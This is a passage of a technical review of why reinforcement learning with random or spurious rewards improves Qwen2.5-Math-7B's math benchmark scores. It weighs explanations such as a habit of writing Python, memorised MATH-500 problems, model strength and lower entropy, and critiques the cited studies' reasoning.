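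Experiments that push models directly towards Python also give ambiguous results. When Shao and colleagues made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fell from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. This supports the idea that writing code helps the Qwen model but not the Llama model. However, a prompt of Latin placeholder text raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to 68.8%, so the 15-point gain may not have come from using Python.

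They also tried to suppress the habit by rewarding only answers without Python. With this condition, the format reward no longer improved scores. The reward for wrong labels still produced its full gain on MATH-500, but a smaller gain on harder tests. They report no such test for random rewards, and adding a no-Python condition would make the reward depend on the text. Preventing the model from sampling Python would instead keep the rewards random.

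### Memorised test problems

A bias toward likely tokens would also raise test scores if the model had already seen the test problems and their solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* checked for this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue. The table shows how often they reproduced the remaining 40% word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
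| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On the newer LiveMathBench, Qwen's score was only 2.0%. These results are strong evidence that the Qwen model's training data contained much of MATH-500.

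They do not show that random rewards work by retrieving those answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found another source of improvement. The official chat template, the fixed text that wraps each question, sharply lowers the untrained model's accuracy. Training with random rewards mostly restored the accuracy the untrained model has without the template. The paper takes this as a sign of memorization, but a model that had only adapted to the template would recover in the same way.

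The paper also connects memory to clipping. It compares tokens in memorised answers to a token with probability 0.85, which can never reach the upper threshold, whereas tokens in unfamiliar arithmetic are closer to 0.5 and mostly stay inside their intervals. But a likely token gains mainly when other tokens are clipped, and those tokens hold more probability when the leading token has only 0.5. The difference between 0.85 and 0.5 therefore doesn't explain why only memorised answers would benefit.

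Memorization and the habit of writing Python may not be separate explanations. The model's continuations of truncated problems often contain Python, which suggests that it learned some test problems together with solutions in code. Shao and colleagues found that it stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it does not depend only on stored answers. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story. Both results would fit a model that remembers a type of problem along with a way to solve it.

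### Random rewards on new problems

If memory is necessary, random rewards should fail on problems the model cannot have seen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from RandomCalculation, a program that builds arithmetic expressions from the integers 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. There were separate sets for expressions with 5 and 10 calculation steps, each with 700 training problems and 300 validation problems.

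With true rewards, performance improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave small, unreliable gains at 5 steps that faded at 10. Reversing the true reward made performance collapse.

The comparison between true and random rewards is not quite fair. Exact answers such as 8586.00036544592 are almost impossible to hit, so the true reward was graded from 0 to 1. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, it was

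1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is here a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The random reward was still 0 or 1. Validation also used the graded score, so it measured closeness to the answer, which is different from MATH-500 accuracy.

The experiment changed the type of problem as well as its novelty. Long decimal arithmetic leaves little room for choosing a better method or avoiding a muddled explanation, so even a useful habit might not help there. Giving new word problems to the models trained on DeepScaleR would be closer to the original result. AIME 2025 is a small test of this kind. Shao and colleagues found that most of the gains from spurious rewards vanished on it, with changes between −0.4 and +4.5 points for the rewards other than true labels. They warn that with only 30 problems, differences below about 2 points may mean nothing.

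The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* goes further, saying that random rewards should improve scores only if a model has certain kinds of contamination. If so, researchers could use a random-reward run to detect contamination in new models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues instead that the surprising effects of reinforcement learning, including those of spurious rewards, occur only when the model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the test. Its examples of such tasks are the Operation and Counterfactual parts of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems on which it found no contamination.

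*Probe with Participation Trophies* provides stronger evidence against using random rewards to detect contamination. A version of OLMo-2-7B was trained with random rewards on prompts whose questions were strings of random tokens, then tested on newly generated arithmetic problems. In 32 runs that kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. When the instruction was also random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

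The random questions had no answers to memorize, so the best run must have strengthened a general way of responding to maths prompts. However, its 68.5% is the highest result of 32 runs and is weak evidence of the average effect. The model's later training had also included task-focused data, so it may already have learned this type of problem even though the test items were new.

### Traces of memory inside the model

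Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the network. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on spurious rewards, and labelled a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This label is too broad, because it would also cover a problem that the model had merely learned to answer in the proper format.

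Yan and colleagues copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and checked whether the correct answers returned. Recovery stayed high through layer 20 and dropped at layer 21. It was also much stronger for the feed-forward blocks, which researchers often regard as the network's store of facts, than for the attention heads. Llama showed no such pattern. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it.

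Restoring the original feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20 of the trained model lowered accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 problems from 98% to 86% but left accuracy on LiveMathBench at 70%.

However, the original model scored 78% on the leaked problems in the same test, although leaked problems are by definition ones it had got wrong. Training therefore added only 20 points on these problems, and the reset removed 12 of those points. The reset also lowered accuracy on leaked MinervaMath problems from 88% to 72%, even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only about one of the 272 MinervaMath problems when given the first 60%. These layers seem to matter even for problems whose wording the model has not memorised.

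In a second, more selective intervention, Yan and colleagues trained a detector on layer 19 to recognise leaked problems and weakened 50 neurons whenever it fired. It fired on 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 problems, and 19 answers became wrong. It never fired on the 30 AIME 2025 problems or on 100 LiveMathBench problems. This is good evidence that some of the new answers depend on a pathway specific to familiar problems. But 109 of the 128 answers stayed correct, so either the intervention only partly weakened that pathway or most of the gain does not depend on it.

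The study is weaker evidence about random rewards than about spurious rewards in general, because its perplexity results come from checkpoints trained on wrong labels. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model. On MATH-500, it fell for the correct answers but rose for the full text, which Yan and colleagues interpret as a shortcut from the question to a stored answer. Rewards based on wrong labels depend on what the model writes, so they could create such a shortcut in ways that random rewards cannot.

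### Model strength

*Exploration vs Exploitation* explains the gains through the number of correct answers in each group. Suppose that n of G rollouts are correct. With true rewards, the correct rollouts' rewards, each measured from the group mean, add up to

n(1 − n/G).

Random rewards divert some credit from correct answers to wrong ones. The paper calls this loss "damage" and shows that, with coin-flip rewards and n correct answers in a group of G, it has mean n(G − n)/G and variance n(G − n)/(4G). When most answers are correct, both decrease as n grows. The paper infers that damage is smaller for stronger models, which are therefore more likely to improve.

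The inference fails because the mean damage equals the credit that true rewards would have given, so correct answers receive zero credit on average, whatever n is. The table gives the values for groups of 16.

| Correct answers | Credit with true rewards | Mean damage | Mean credit with random rewards | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
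| 14 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.66 |

The damage is smaller for a strong model only because it had less credit to lose. The formula is also symmetric, so the damage is the same for a model with 2 correct answers out of 16 as for one with 14. The paper tries to distinguish these two cases by splitting the damage according to which error is more common in a group, rewarding wrong answers or failing to reward correct ones. For strong models, less of the damage comes from groups where the first error is more common. But the split doesn't change the total damage, and the average credit is still zero.

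The model can explain only a little of why training is steadier at high accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports noticeably smoother curves for models that start near 70% than for those that start near 50%. If every problem were equally hard, the standard deviation would be only 8% lower at 70% than at 50%.

The paper's experiments are more informative than its formula. R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained more than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which shows that the effect is not limited to Qwen models and that contamination does not guarantee it. This does not show that the effect can occur without contamination, because according to the paper, both the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher are contaminated on MATH-500. The distilled model also writes long answers, so its score could rise just because more of them finish within the 8,192-token limit.

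*Probe with Participation Trophies* tested the strength account by separating the rollouts from the model that learns from them. It used two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, when the developers add more task-focused data. Each checkpoint generated a set of rollouts, and the researchers trained both checkpoints on both sets with the same random rewards. The table summarises 16 runs per row.

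| Rollouts from | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy at start | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and the same rewards, so the difference must come from what it had already learned, not from the number of wrongly rewarded answers. This is consistent with the gains depending on existing habits or knowledge, although the experiment does not identify which ones.

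The averages hide how uneven the runs were. In the second row, the best run gained 66.5 points, nearly all of the 72 points the 16 runs gained together. The other 15 averaged about 0.4 points. This looks more like an occasional lucky jump than a steady push toward likely tokens. The gains were more widespread in the last row, where the 15 runs other than the best averaged almost 12 points.

### Lower entropy and accuracy

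A pull toward likely tokens lowers policy entropy, so the gains might come from a more concentrated policy alone, without any particular habit or memory. *Exploration vs Exploitation* cites earlier studies in which models trained directly for low entropy, with no answer checking, scored higher. In its own runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR, however, lower entropy was not necessary for a gain. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds.

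It is also not sufficient. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved little in the clipped runs on past AIME problems, and in one example entropy fell while the model settled on a worse policy. R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, improved steadily in the early epochs on the same problems.

As in the example at the start of this section, the paper's interpretation is that concentrating probability on the model's most likely solutions helps when those solutions are mostly correct. This may be the case for a strong model on easy problems. On hard problems, concentration can reinforce a wrong solution. How hard the problems are for the model therefore matters more than the model family or how much entropy falls.

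However, the models in the AIME comparison differ in size, earlier training and rollout length. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also infers from the results which models had mostly correct solutions to concentrate on. Researchers could measure this before training by sampling many answers to each problem and checking how often the most common one is correct. If random rewards worked only by concentrating a model on its existing answers, they could raise its score to roughly this majority-vote accuracy at most.
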